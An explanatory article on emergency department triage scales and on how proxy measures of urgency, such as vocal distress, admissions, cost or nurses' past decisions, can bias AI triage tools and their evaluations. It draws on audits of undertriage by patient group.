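# Proxy targets in AI triage: what research on undertriage shows about misleading signs of urgency

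## Triage, undertriage and how AI enters the queue

Triage is the sorting of patients by how soon they need care. Aacharya, Gastmans and Denier (2011), in *Emergency department triage*, trace the word to the French *trier*, to sort, which was first used for farm produce. Today it mostly refers to a nurse assigning an urgency level to each new arrival at an emergency department. Undertriage is the error of assigning a lower level than the patient's condition requires, and overtriage is the error of assigning a higher one. Software now contributes to some of these decisions, either by advising the nurse or by interacting with the patient directly.

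Sorting patients matters only when some of them have to wait. Aacharya and colleagues repeat three conditions for triage from earlier work by Iserson and Moskop: resources are at least modestly scarce, a health worker briefly assesses each patient's needs, and that worker follows an established system for setting priorities. A wrong triage level does almost no harm when doctors are idle, because one comes anyway, but in a full department it can leave the patient waiting for hours. Full departments are common, and *Emergency department overcrowding* (Li, McLeod and colleagues, 2026) describes a Canadian problem that has lasted more than three decades and is still getting worse.

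### Four decisions about one patient

About 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel conceived it in 1998. The nurse works through four decision points in order, A to D. One practice case in the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) is a 57-year-old who has had a cough for several days and reports a temperature of 38.3°C the night before.

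At point A, the nurse asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, defibrillation or a large volume of fluid. Patients who need one are assigned level 1, but this patient doesn't.

Patients are level 2 at point B if they are stable now but could easily get worse, if their treatment cannot wait, or if they have new confusion, severe pain or severe distress. Examples include a possible stroke and a fever in someone on chemotherapy. The 57-year-old appears at first to have pneumonia or a viral illness, and nothing so far puts them at level 2.

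At point C, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the patient will need before the department can decide where they go next. No resources means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. Each kind counts once, so two blood tests are one resource, while a blood test and a chest X-ray are two. Tablets, splints and a phone call to the family doctor don't count as resources. This patient would probably need blood tests and a chest X-ray, which gives a provisional level 3.

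Point D is a check on vital signs. For adults, the limits are a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 and an oxygen saturation below 92%. The patient's heart rate of 100 is within the limit, but they are taking 26 breaths a minute and their oxygen saturation is 90%, so the nurse should move them up to level 2. Without those measurements, they would have looked like anyone else with a cough and been undertriaged at level 3.

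When a reading falls outside the limits, the nurse must reconsider the triage level but does not have to change it. In another of the association's cases, a 34-year-old with abdominal pain has a heart rate of 102 and otherwise normal signs, and she stays at level 3. A 72-year-old with advanced lung disease and an infected cat bite is harder to judge. Her lung disease could explain her poor readings, but so could sepsis, and the steroids she inhales may mute her response to an infection, so she moves up to level 2. Beta blockers can also hide a warning sign by holding down a heart rate that would otherwise climb as blood pressure falls, so a normal pulse is weaker evidence that a patient taking them is stable.

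The Emergency Nurses Association describes the ESI as a proxy measure of physiological stability and the risk of deterioration. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what one cares about, in this case the patient's real urgency. The association also warns against letting conditions in the department influence the level assigned. Triage nurses have tended to assign levels according to how many beds are free, and colleagues sometimes press them to downgrade a patient when the department is crowded.

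Other countries use different kinds of scales. In the Manchester Triage System, which Zaloznik Djordjevic, Fekonja and Strnad (2026) review in *Manchester Triage System*, the nurse picks one of 53 flowcharts by presenting complaint and looks for "discriminators", signs such as severe pain or reduced consciousness that determine the level. Each level has a maximum wait, from 0 to 240 minutes, while the ESI has no such targets. With the Canadian scale, the nurse starts from a standard list of complaints and adjusts the level using modifiers such as vital signs, pain or how an injury happened. Its targets range from immediate care to 120 minutes. A 2016 revision added a modifier that lets nurses raise frail patients from level 4 or 5 to level 3, as Bullard, Musgrave and colleagues (2017) describe in *Revisions to the Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS) Guidelines*. The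 Netherlands Triage Standard has six levels, U0 to U5, and covers general practice phone lines and ambulance control rooms as well as emergency departments, so its levels specify a type of help as well as a deadline, such as an ambulance within 15 minutes at U1 or a family doctor within about three hours at U3.

### What the person deciding can see and hear

In the emergency department, the nurse can examine the patient in person. Skin colour, breathing effort and pulse may be enough to identify someone who needs help at once, and a cuff and finger probe measure blood pressure and oxygen saturation. The encounter lasts only two to four minutes, according to Aacharya and colleagues, but it gives the nurse evidence that does not depend on how well the patient describes their symptoms.

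A nurse on a telephone advice line has only the caller's voice to go on when deciding how urgent the problem is and what sort of help fits it, from advice on the phone to an ambulance. *The telephone nursing dialogue process*, a review of research on such calls, describes how nurses build a mental picture of the caller to make up for not seeing them. Some nurses touch the corresponding place on their own body while checking that the caller means the same spot. Swedish nurses interviewed for *To feel emotional concern* spoke of the risk that people exaggerate their symptoms or play them down.

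When some Swedish health centres moved triage from phone calls to written messages and forms, nurses said they had lost their "clinical ear". *Nurses’ experiences of text-based digital triage at primary healthcare centres in Sweden* reports that they missed hearing patients' breathing, coughing, expressions of pain, tone and mental state. They gained photographs of wounds and rashes, but these helped with a narrower range of problems.

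An ambulance dispatcher often has to decide what to send based on a bystander's description. According to *The SEE-IT Trial*, callers to 999 in Britain sometimes give inaccurate information because of language barriers, the shock of being at the scene or a lack of medical knowledge. Live video from the caller's phone is starting to change this. *They were sort of in the room with me* reports that Norwegian centres introduced video in 2019, but dispatchers there are instructed to switch it on only after a first critical assessment, which still depends on what they hear. Earlier research cited in *Video Streaming or Telephone Communication During Emergency Medical Services Dispatch Calls* found that video was used in 1.4% of general emergency calls but in nearly half of trauma cases.

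### Two errors that pull against each other

Suppose 1,000 people come to a department and 100 of them truly need care soon. The numbers here are invented.

| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked urgent | 80 | 180 (overtriage) | 260 |
| Ranked not urgent | 20 (undertriage) | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent patients whom the triage method ranks as urgent. In this case it is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The other 20 are undertriaged. Some researchers report undertriage as a share of urgent patients, which here is 20%, and others as a share of all 1,000 patients, which is 2%. Two published rates can therefore differ widely even when the triage methods perform about equally well.

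Now suppose the nurse has a rough sense of each patient's risk and calls everyone above some cut-off urgent. Lowering the cut-off reduces undertriage, and might catch 95 of the 100 urgent patients. But many people with nothing urgent look much like the 15 newly caught, so the lower cut-off might also bring in 450 of the other 900. The urgent queue would then grow from 260 people to 545, and only about one in six would belong there, compared with nearly one in three before. The 95 urgent patients would be waiting in a much longer line for the same doctors, so enough overtriage can itself delay urgent care.

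Most systems lean towards caution, accepting more overtriage to reduce undertriage. The American College of Surgeons has suggested acceptable rates for trauma patients of 5% for undertriage and 25–35% for overtriage. Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues cite these figures in *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (2022), but note that no accepted standard covers patients in general. In the Manchester system, a single high-risk discriminator is enough to raise a patient's urgency level. Bullard and colleagues describe the Canadian levels as "highly sensitive but not specific", meaning that they catch most urgent patients but also include many who could have waited.

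Better information can reduce both errors at once. For example, the oxygen reading at point D identifies the patient with the dangerous cough without moving every other patient with a cough up a level. A new input that contains no information about urgency can only shift the balance between the two errors or make both worse.

The table also depends on knowing which 100 patients were truly urgent. Researchers have to choose a reference standard, the measure of true urgency against which they score each decision. Zaloznik Djordjevic and colleagues found no universally accepted standard for the Manchester system. The studies they reviewed used hospital admission, intensive care, death and resource use, none of which is quite the same as urgency.

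### Urgency, severity and resource use

Urgency is how much worse off a patient will be for waiting, while severity is how ill they are. The two often go together, but a health worker with a needle-stick injury may feel well and still be ESI level 2, because preventive treatment has to start quickly. A patient unconscious from low blood sugar is level 1 and may go home the same day once treated. The Emergency Nurses Association tells nurses that the likelihood of discharge has no bearing on a level 1 decision.

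Even urgency covers more than one thing. The Canadian guidelines distinguish high risk from high acuity. In their example, someone who arrives stable after a dangerous accident is level 2 and needs close watching, but should not displace a patient at a lower level who is in more distress. Dislocated joints are level 3 largely because putting them back relieves pain, even where a delay would do no lasting harm.

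Resource use is a third quantity, and the ESI explicitly includes it. Levels 1 and 2 reflect danger, while levels 3 to 5 reflect how many resources the nurse expects the patient to need. The same healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat is level 4 in a department that usually takes a throat culture and level 5 in one that doesn't. This also complicates comparisons between scales. In *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization*, van Wegen, Fransen and colleagues (2025) compared the ESI with the Manchester and Netherlands systems at Dutch hospitals and found the lowest resource use in the ESI's bottom level. This is partly to be expected, because the ESI assigns its bottom levels by predicting resource use.

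### Four kinds of AI

Outcome-prediction models use what staff record at the triage desk, such as age, vital signs and main complaint, to estimate the chance of a later event. TriageGO, which began as research at Johns Hopkins University, estimates a patient's risk of needing intensive care, an emergency procedure or admission, and suggests a triage level to the nurse. The choice of training target, the recorded quantity a model learns to predict, affects how it ranks patients. Training a model on admissions does little to make it rank the patient with low blood sugar highly. A model trained on nurses' past triage levels will pick up their throat-culture habits, and probably the effects of crowding too. *Performance of the Dutch Triage standard in managing fever in children* lists a busy care centre among the reasons Dutch nurses overrule the level their system generates.

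Speech-analysis systems may use the words of a call, the sound of the voice or both. Copenhagen's emergency medical service has tested software from the Danish company Corti that analyzes calls as they happen and alerts the dispatcher to a suspected cardiac arrest. Designers can also treat vocal stress as an urgency signal, meaning an input taken as evidence that the patient needs care soon.

Language models read what patients write or what staff write about them. In 2024, Williams and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco gave GPT-4, now an old model, pairs of emergency department notes and asked which patient was more urgent. A model that sorts patients' own messages depends on how each patient words them, which puts it in roughly the same position as the Swedish nurses who lost their clinical ear.

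People use consumer chatbots earlier than this, at home, while deciding whether to seek help. The forerunners of these chatbots were symptom checkers, programs that ask a series of questions and then recommend self-care, an appointment or an ambulance. Nguyen and colleagues, some of whom worked for companies in that business, point out that such tools cannot examine anyone, often lack the person's medical history and rely entirely on what the user types. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026, lets users connect their medical records, which can supply some of the missing history, but it still cannot examine them. A chatbot's advice also goes straight to the person who has to act on it, without a triage nurse who could overrule it.

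Health services are adopting these tools at different speeds. Canada has just finished rolling out a 2025 revision of its triage scale nationally, and the committee in charge is only exploring AI support for triage decisions, according to the Canadian Association of Emergency Physicians' *CTAS NAC Committee Annual Report (2025-2026)* (2026).

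## Why a stand-in for urgency can fail some patients more than others

Nobody can observe urgency directly. Measuring it would mean comparing the same patient's outcomes after prompt care and after a delay, but each patient gets only one or the other. Someone with chest pain who sees a doctor at once and recovers might also have recovered after three hours in the waiting room, or might have died there. Anyone who builds or tests a triage method therefore has to use a measurable stand-in for urgency.

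*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls the quantity a decision-maker cares about Y* and the recorded proxy Y. No dataset contains Y*. A model can predict Y very well and still predict Y* poorly, and its accuracy score won't reveal the problem because the score is also based on Y. Some groups suffer when the gap between Y and Y* is wider for them than for other patients.

### Inputs, training targets and reference standards

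A proxy can enter a triage system as an input signal, as the training target or as the reference standard.

Phone triage software might treat a distressed voice as a sign of urgency. It would then give a low score to a caller who calmly describes a heart attack. Evaluators can find such errors fairly easily if they have good records of what later happened to each caller.

A hospital might instead train a model on past admissions. Admission depends on illness, but also on whether the patient has anyone at home. Doctors may admit a frail man with a mild infection because he lives alone, and send a younger woman home a few hours after treating her for a dangerous allergic reaction. The model learns to put the man first, even though the woman needed care sooner. Better inputs would only help it predict admission more accurately.

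Deaths can also mislead a model as a training target, because treatment prevents some of them. If a nurse spots a dying patient and fast care saves them, the patient enters the data as a survivor. Guerdan and colleagues call this an intervention effect. They cite earlier work showing that models that ignore it underestimate the risk of high-risk people who respond best to the intervention. In triage, those are the patients whom a delay would harm most.

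The choice of reference standard matters for testing a tool as well as for training one. If a health service tests a tool by counting how often it agrees with triage nurses, every mistake the tool shares with the nurses counts as a correct decision. A standard based on the treatment patients received has a similar weakness, since it includes only the care that staff decided to give.

### Two groups and one signal

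The following numbers are invented. Two groups of 1,000 people call a phone line, and 100 people in each group have an emergency. In group A, 80% of callers with an emergency sound distressed, but in group B only 40% do. In both groups, 10% of callers without an emergency sound distressed. A model flags everyone who sounds distressed.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies flagged | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
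| Non-emergencies flagged | 90 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| All callers flagged | 170 | 130 |
| Correct decisions (accuracy) | 890 (89%) | 850 (85%) |
| Emergencies missed | 20 (20%) | 60 (60%) |

The model misses three times as many emergencies in group B, yet its accuracy differs by only four points between the groups. The accuracy gap is small because nine-tenths of the calls are non-emergencies, and the model's false alarm rate is the same for both groups. A model that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate. Comparing false alarm rates wouldn't reveal the difference in missed emergencies either.

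Adding a caller's group to the model's inputs does little good. A quiet caller from group B has about a 7% chance of having an emergency, against 2% for a quiet caller from group A. But a distressed caller from group B has a 31% chance, so the model would still put every distressed caller ahead of every quiet one. To find the 60 missed emergencies among group B's 870 quiet callers, the model needs a different signal, such as the answer to a question about breathing.

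Now suppose that the nurses who took earlier calls also judged urgency by distress, and that evaluators use those nurses' decisions as the reference standard. The 170 and 130 callers whom the nurses flagged now count as the truly urgent ones. The model flags the same people, so its measured undertriage is zero in both groups, even though it missed 80 emergencies.

A perfect model would score badly on this test. In group B it would flag the 100 real emergencies, but only 40 of those flags would match the nurses' decisions. The other 60 would count as overtriage, and the 90 distressed callers it correctly did not flag would count as undertriage. Its measured sensitivity would be 31% in group B and 47% in group A. A developer choosing between the two models on these scores would pick the distress detector.

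Real nurses use much more than tone of voice, so real evaluations are less clear-cut than this example. Measured undertriage would usually be above zero, but still too low by the number of errors the nurses and the model share. Guerdan and colleagues describe the "Oracle Test" of Chouldechova and colleagues, a thought experiment in which people consider what concerns would remain if a model predicted the proxy perfectly. The model in this example already does, and it still misses 80 emergencies.

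Skill at describing symptoms can also become a proxy for urgency. In *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, the columnist Sanjay Basu (2026) worries about software that judges need partly by how well patients can put their symptoms into words it recognises. One of Basu's cases is a woman who says only that she feels "just off". Basu accepts that any service with limited capacity has to sort people, and that refusing to do so would favour whoever arrived first or shouted loudest, but says the sorting must track need.

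The arithmetic of the two groups supports Basu's concern if some groups are less likely to use the expected words when they are seriously ill. Education and first language could both cause this difference. Illness can too, because a stroke may take away a person's speech and an infection may leave them confused. Among those patients, the sickest give the poorest descriptions, so the proxy rates the most urgent cases lowest.

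### Cost as a stand-in for illness

A well-documented example of a misleading training target comes from outside triage. US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one product's scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients, and data on their later health. The software scored patients' health needs by predicting their medical costs for the coming year, without using race as an input.

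The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

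The explanation is that Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care such as transport, work and child care, as well as lower trust and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. They simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%.

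Label choice bias is the difference between the best possible prediction of the outcome of interest and the prediction of a model trained on a recorded label, or training target. Nobody can observe that best prediction, so Obermeyer and colleagues compared labels with each other. They trained three new models on the same data and looked at which patients each model ranked in the top 3%.

| Training target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
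|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Someone choosing by overall performance could defend any of the three labels, but the Black share nearly doubles from the first to the last. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Switching to a label that combined health and cost reduced that bias by 84%, measured by Black patients' excess chronic conditions at a given score.

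Doctors had the final say on many enrolments but corrected only a little of the problem. About 19.2% of the people enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked people at random within each band of scores. This is weak evidence that a human reviewer will catch a bad training target.

Chronic illness over a year differs from urgency over the next few hours, so these percentages don't carry over to an emergency department. The mechanism could carry over wherever the training target depends on how much care people manage to get. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021), Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. The cost model passed the usual check, which compares a model's predictions with its own target.

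The two had raised a broader worry about health data four years earlier, in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017). They argue that neither the outcome nor the inputs are measured well in health care, whereas most prediction problems at least have a well-measured outcome. As a result, a health care model can reproduce existing errors and even magnify them.

A stroke enters an emergency department's records, for example, only if the patient comes in, a doctor suspects a stroke and someone orders a scan. The data therefore reflect a mixture of stroke risk, the patient's readiness to seek care and the doctor's readiness to test. The model's inputs have the same flaw, since a history of high blood pressure appears only if somebody once measured it. A person who rarely sees a doctor looks healthy in the inputs and is also less likely to have a stroke on record. Both errors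 make the person's risk look low, so the model appears to be right.

A model's inputs can also reflect the clinician's own suspicion. If a doctor has already ordered a brain scan, a model that sees the order can predict a stroke workup without adding any information about the patient. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* that a model helps only if it does more than predict what the clinician was already going to do.

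### Outcomes that nobody recorded

The missing scans in the stroke example are a case of selective labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes this as a problem in which past decisions hide the true outcome for some people. A hospital learns what was wrong with the patients its doctors examined, but it may never find out what was wrong with a caller whom a nurse told to stay at home.

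Suppose doctors examine only those of the 2,000 callers who sounded distressed, and confirm 80 emergencies in group A and 40 in group B. If a developer counts everyone else as a non-emergency, the emergency rate in the data will be 8% for group A and 4% for group B, although the true rate is 10% for both. Any input that helps the model recognise group B will then look like evidence of lower risk.

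Leaving out the unexamined callers is no better, because the remaining data contain no quiet callers and a model can't learn from them which quiet callers are in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that standard corrections for a skewed sample often fail here. Those corrections give extra weight to the rare examined cases of a neglected type, which is impossible if there aren't any.

Developers of medical machine learning models commonly count untested patients as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) points out that many models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, take their labels from definitions based on laboratory tests. An untested patient is therefore labeled negative. If doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk, the model will rate that group as lower risk. Clinicians who follow the model may then test the group even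 less, which would make the next round of training data worse.

*Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024) used later records to count strokes that the first doctor had missed in Florida emergency departments. Doctors missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in others, mostly because they tested Black patients less. A model trained on the first doctor's diagnosis would reproduce this difference. Few conditions show up as clearly in later records, so the same method won't work for everything a triage nurse has to consider.

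Child-protection hotlines resemble telephone triage in that staff learn the outcome only for the calls they decide to investigate. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) uses simulations to test one proposed remedy, which is to use the experts' decision as the label wherever experts consistently agree and the recorded outcome elsewhere. This method did best in every simulation except the one designed to make it fail. But it depends on experts agreeing for good reasons. If nurses all judged urgency by how distressed callers sounded, they would agree that quiet callers were not urgent, and the method would label any emergencies among those callers as safe.

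### What optimisation adds

So far, the distress signal has been wrong by a fixed amount. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes what happens once people start to rely on a measure. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Suppose nurses mislabel one call in 20 at random. A model trained on enough calls will mostly average out these mistakes, because nothing about a call predicts them. But if the nurses overlook quiet callers, quietness predicts the label, and the model will use it. More data will only make the model reproduce this pattern more exactly. Obermeyer and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their case, where "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

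How much a model can do this depends on what the software automates. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) distinguishes programs that apply an existing rule, as in some welfare offices, from programs that derive a new rule from past examples. Software that follows the four decision points of the ESI applies an existing rule, and a nurse can dispute any step. A model trained on admissions derives its own rule and will use any input that improves the prediction, including inputs that no clinician would accept as a reason to make somebody wait.

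A noisy score puts callers at the top of the list partly because they are ill and partly because it happens to overstate how ill they are. The average overstatement is larger higher up the list.

Callers can change their behaviour too. Suppose callers in group A learn that people who sound upset get through faster, and 30% of the group's quiet callers start to sound distressed, whether or not they have an emergency. The model now catches six more emergencies in group A, but it also flags 243 more people who don't have one. Across both groups, the urgent queue grows from 300 to 549, and the share of real emergencies in it falls from 40% to 23%. Group B's callers haven't changed their behaviour, but the 40 emergencies the model catches there now wait in a queue almost twice as long.

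These callers aren't necessarily lying, since many may be convinced that they need help quickly. The effect also depends on whether they know, or guess, what the software responds to. Some signals are much harder to change at will than others. It is easier to raise one's voice or repeat a phrase that worked for a neighbour than to lower the oxygen reading from a finger probe.

### When an imperfect proxy still helps

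Nurses also rely on proxies, and the ESI is itself a proxy. A tool should therefore be compared with triage without it, and an imperfect tool may well do better. According to *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, such comparisons are rare, but where they exist, machine judgement often appears less biased than human judgement, even after training on historical data. One plausible reason is the averaging described above. A model trained on many nurses' decisions can avoid mistakes caused by one nurse's tiredness or bad shift, but it will keep the mistakes that most of the nurses share.

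The distress detector would be an improvement only if it did better than the nurses do alone. This comparison assumes that the nurses raise as many false alarms as the detector does.

| Emergencies nurses catch alone (A, B) | Emergencies the model catches (A, B) | Effect of switching to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 30 | 80, 40 | Better for both groups |
| 60, 50 | 80, 40 | Ten more caught overall, but ten more missed in group B |
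| 75, 65 | 80, 40 | Twenty fewer caught overall |

In the first case, rejecting the model because it is unfair to group B would leave group B worse off. In the second, an evaluator who looked only at the total would approve a change that harms group B. Evaluators have to break down the results by group and hold false alarms constant, since any method can catch more emergencies by flagging more people.

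The comparison also needs a measure of urgency that doesn't come from the nurses' own decisions. Selective labels make this difficult, because outcomes are missing for the patients on whom the tool and the nurses disagree. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that the human may have acted on information the algorithm never receives. A nurse who sees that a patient is grey and sweating may be right to overrule a low score. Without strong assumptions about why the outcomes are missing, the data may give only a range for how well the tool performs compared with the nurses.

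In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer deal with this by checking their model against patients' health outcomes. The model predicts heart attacks, and they use it to find patients whose predicted risk doesn't fit the doctor's decision about whether to test. They then use the outcomes to judge whether the doctor made a mistake or had information the model lacked. They found that doctors tested predictably low-risk patients who did not benefit and left predictably high-risk patients untested. The model was imperfect but still useful there because its errors differed from the doctors'.

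A distress detector helps much less when nurses already listen for distress. If staff use it only to move callers up the queue, it can't directly lower anyone's urgency level, but it will catch few emergencies that the nurses missed. If callers learn what it responds to, a comparison made before launch will no longer reflect its performance.

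## Checking triage scales against what happened to patients

A fair comparison between triage nurses and software needs a measure of urgency that does not come from the nurses' own decisions. Hospital records provide an imperfect one. They show which patients later needed a breathing tube, a transfusion or an intensive care bed, so researchers can check the triage level a nurse gave each of them on arrival.

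### Five million visits in California

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, compared triage ratings with what happened to patients in 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. Nurses there used version 4 of the index, which the Emergency Nurses Association replaced with version 5 in 2023.

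Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses first agreed on which treatments and events show that a patient was seriously ill, and sorted them into four grades. Grade 1 covers death in the department and lifesaving steps within an hour of arrival, such as a breathing tube or admission straight to intensive care. Grade 2 includes breathing support through a mask, a second list of drugs, and a breathing tube placed more than an hour after arrival. Grades 3 and 4 are less critical. The team also counted how many kinds of resource each patient used, following the ESI's own rules as far as the records allowed.

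An algorithm then compared these facts with the nurse's decision. It classed level 2 patients as undertriaged if they then received a grade 1 intervention, and level 3 patients if they received a grade 1 or 2 intervention. Level 4 patients counted as undertriaged if they were admitted to hospital or used at least two kinds of resource, and level 5 patients if they used any resource. Level 2 or 3 patients who used fewer than two kinds of resource counted as overtriaged.

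The team read more than 400 charts while refining these rules. Pairs of reviewers then read another 200 randomly chosen charts without seeing the algorithm's answers, and agreed with the algorithm 96% of the time. Most disagreements involved pain, long consultations or social and psychological problems, which the records capture badly. The reviewers were the eight clinicians who had written the rules, so the 96% shows that the algorithm does what they intended but is weaker evidence that they had defined urgency correctly.

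By this standard, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%. The undertriage rate is low mainly because most visits were not urgent. Among patients who had a grade 1 or 2 intervention, nurses had assigned only 65.9% to level 1 or 2. They had assigned the other third to levels for people who could wait, including stroke patients at level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs and patients at level 3 with septic shock. Of those who needed a grade 1 intervention, nurses had assigned 39.1% to level 1, 46.8% to level 2 and 14.1% to a less urgent level.

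Many of the errors were minor, such as assigning level 4 to a patient who needed both an X-ray and a blood test. Sax and colleagues classed 57,794 visits, about 1.1% of all visits, as "meaningful" undertriage. Some of these may have been easy to prevent. In 11,984 of the meaningful undertriage visits, a level 3 patient needed concentrated glucose, and more than half of these patients were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, a type of tablet that lowers blood sugar. A note about those prescriptions on the nurse's screen could have prompted an earlier check.

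The next table sets the raw undertriage rates, calculated from the study's counts, beside its adjusted relative risks.

| Comparison | Undertriaged, share of all visits | Adjusted relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black vs White patients | 4.0% vs 3.1% | 1.18 |
| Women vs men | 3.0% vs 3.7% | 0.81 |
| Aged 80 or over vs 18–29 | 3.0% vs 3.3% | 0.66 |
| Taking insulin or a sulfonylurea vs not | 4.7% vs 3.2% | 1.30 |
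| Intensive care in the past 30 days vs none | 5.7% vs 3.3% | 1.37 |

The adjustment accounts for vital signs, other illnesses, the hospital and several other factors. For recent intensive care, the higher risk is 37% in the study's text but 30% in its table. Black patients were also slightly more likely to be overtriaged, so nurses seem to have judged their needs less accurately in both directions. Black men had a 41% higher risk of undertriage than White women. A regression on this scale can't show that a nurse would rank two otherwise identical patients differently, which matched comparisons by race try to do. Undertriage rates also varied threefold between hospitals, a wider spread than any in the table.

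### Children, and a danger the records leave out

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2024), in *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients*, applied the same approach to 1,016,816 children's visits in the same health system. Nurses assigned the correct level in only 34.1% of visits, overtriaged 58.5% and undertriaged 7.4%. After adjustment, undertriage was more common in boys, children aged six or over, children with other illnesses and those who came by ambulance. It was also more common in Asian, Black and Hispanic children than in White children.

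Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, found nearly the same rates in children who came because of their mental health or behaviour. Of the 74,564 visits to 15 US emergency departments that they could classify, 57.1% were overtriaged and 8.5% were undertriaged.

Much of that overtriage may not be real. The ESI handbook assigns level 2 to patients who are a danger to themselves or others, and nurses gave that level to more than four-fifths of these children. But the registry that Hoffmann and colleagues used doesn't record whether a patient is a danger to themselves or others. A level 2 decision counted as correct only if the registry recorded abnormal vital signs, severe pain, reduced consciousness or an emergency drug. A suicidal 15-year-old with a normal pulse would therefore count as overtriaged even if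 the nurse had followed the handbook. Hoffmann and colleagues list this as a limitation.

Their findings on race are also harder to interpret than the Californian ones. The raw undertriage rates were similar, at 8.1% for Hispanic children, 8.3% for Black children and 8.5% for White children. After adjustment, the odds of undertriage rather than correct triage were 46% higher for Hispanic children and 28% higher for Black children than for White children. One plausible reason is that the adjustment compares children within the same hospital. If hospitals that see more Hispanic and Black children undertriage less often overall, pooling the visits would hide gaps within hospitals. But the adjusted gaps depend on the model, whereas the gap between Black and White adults in California appears in the raw counts. The language gap among children also appears in the raw counts, with rates of 10.4%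 for Spanish speakers and 8.3% for English speakers.

Hoffmann and colleagues add that biased testing or treatment later in the visit could also distort these rates.

### An eight-minute delay

A triage error harms a patient only if it changes what happens next. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in the same adult visits in *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*. After adjustment, undertriaged patients with high-acuity needs received care 8 minutes later than similar patients whom nurses had ranked correctly. Overtriaged patients with minor problems received care 3 minutes later and stayed in the department 42 minutes longer than correctly ranked ones.

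The average delay of eight minutes is short, which suggests that staff often catch the mistake. A nurse may notice someone getting worse in the waiting room, or the department may be quiet enough that a doctor comes soon anyway. But a few patients may have waited much longer than the average. If nine patients in ten lost no time, the tenth would have lost 80 minutes.

The 2023 audit's definition of error also misses some of the worst delays. Suppose a patient needs a breathing tube immediately, but a nurse assigns level 2 and the tube goes in after 70 minutes. Because this is after the first hour, the tube counts as only a grade 2 intervention, and the algorithm classes the patient as correctly triaged. If the tube had gone in after 50 minutes, the same decision would have counted as undertriage.

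The audit left out people who went home before a clinician saw them, some of whom may have been seriously ill and waiting too long. It also missed any patient whose heart attack doctors failed to recognise, since that patient would not have been treated for it. The 8-minute figure therefore covers only patients whose illness staff recognised and treated during the visit. The others could have suffered much greater harm, and there is no way to tell from these records how many there were.

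Death rates would also be hard to compare, because undertriaged high-acuity patients had more chronic illness and more recent hospital care than correctly triaged ones. They might have done worse even without a delay.

### Other ways to decide who was urgent

According to a review that Sax and colleagues cite, more than three-quarters of earlier studies relied on expert opinion about patients' records or simulated cases. An expert can consider pain, confusion and distress, which an algorithm working from drug orders will miss. However, experts often work from the triage nurse's notes. In *At Risk of Undertriage?* (Grossmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues, 2012), two experts who reviewed triage notes agreed on 92% of patients. Both read the same notes, so if a nurse had failed to ask about chest pain, neither expert could have known.

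At a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil, the treating physician enters a second ESI level at the end of each visit, for administrative reasons, knowing how the visit turned out. In *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018) compared the nurse's and physician's levels for 96,071 visits. After merging levels 1 and 2 and levels 4 and 5, they found that the two ratings disagreed in 17% of visits. The physician has far more information than the nurse had, but a physician who also underestimates an illness will confirm the nurse's mistake.

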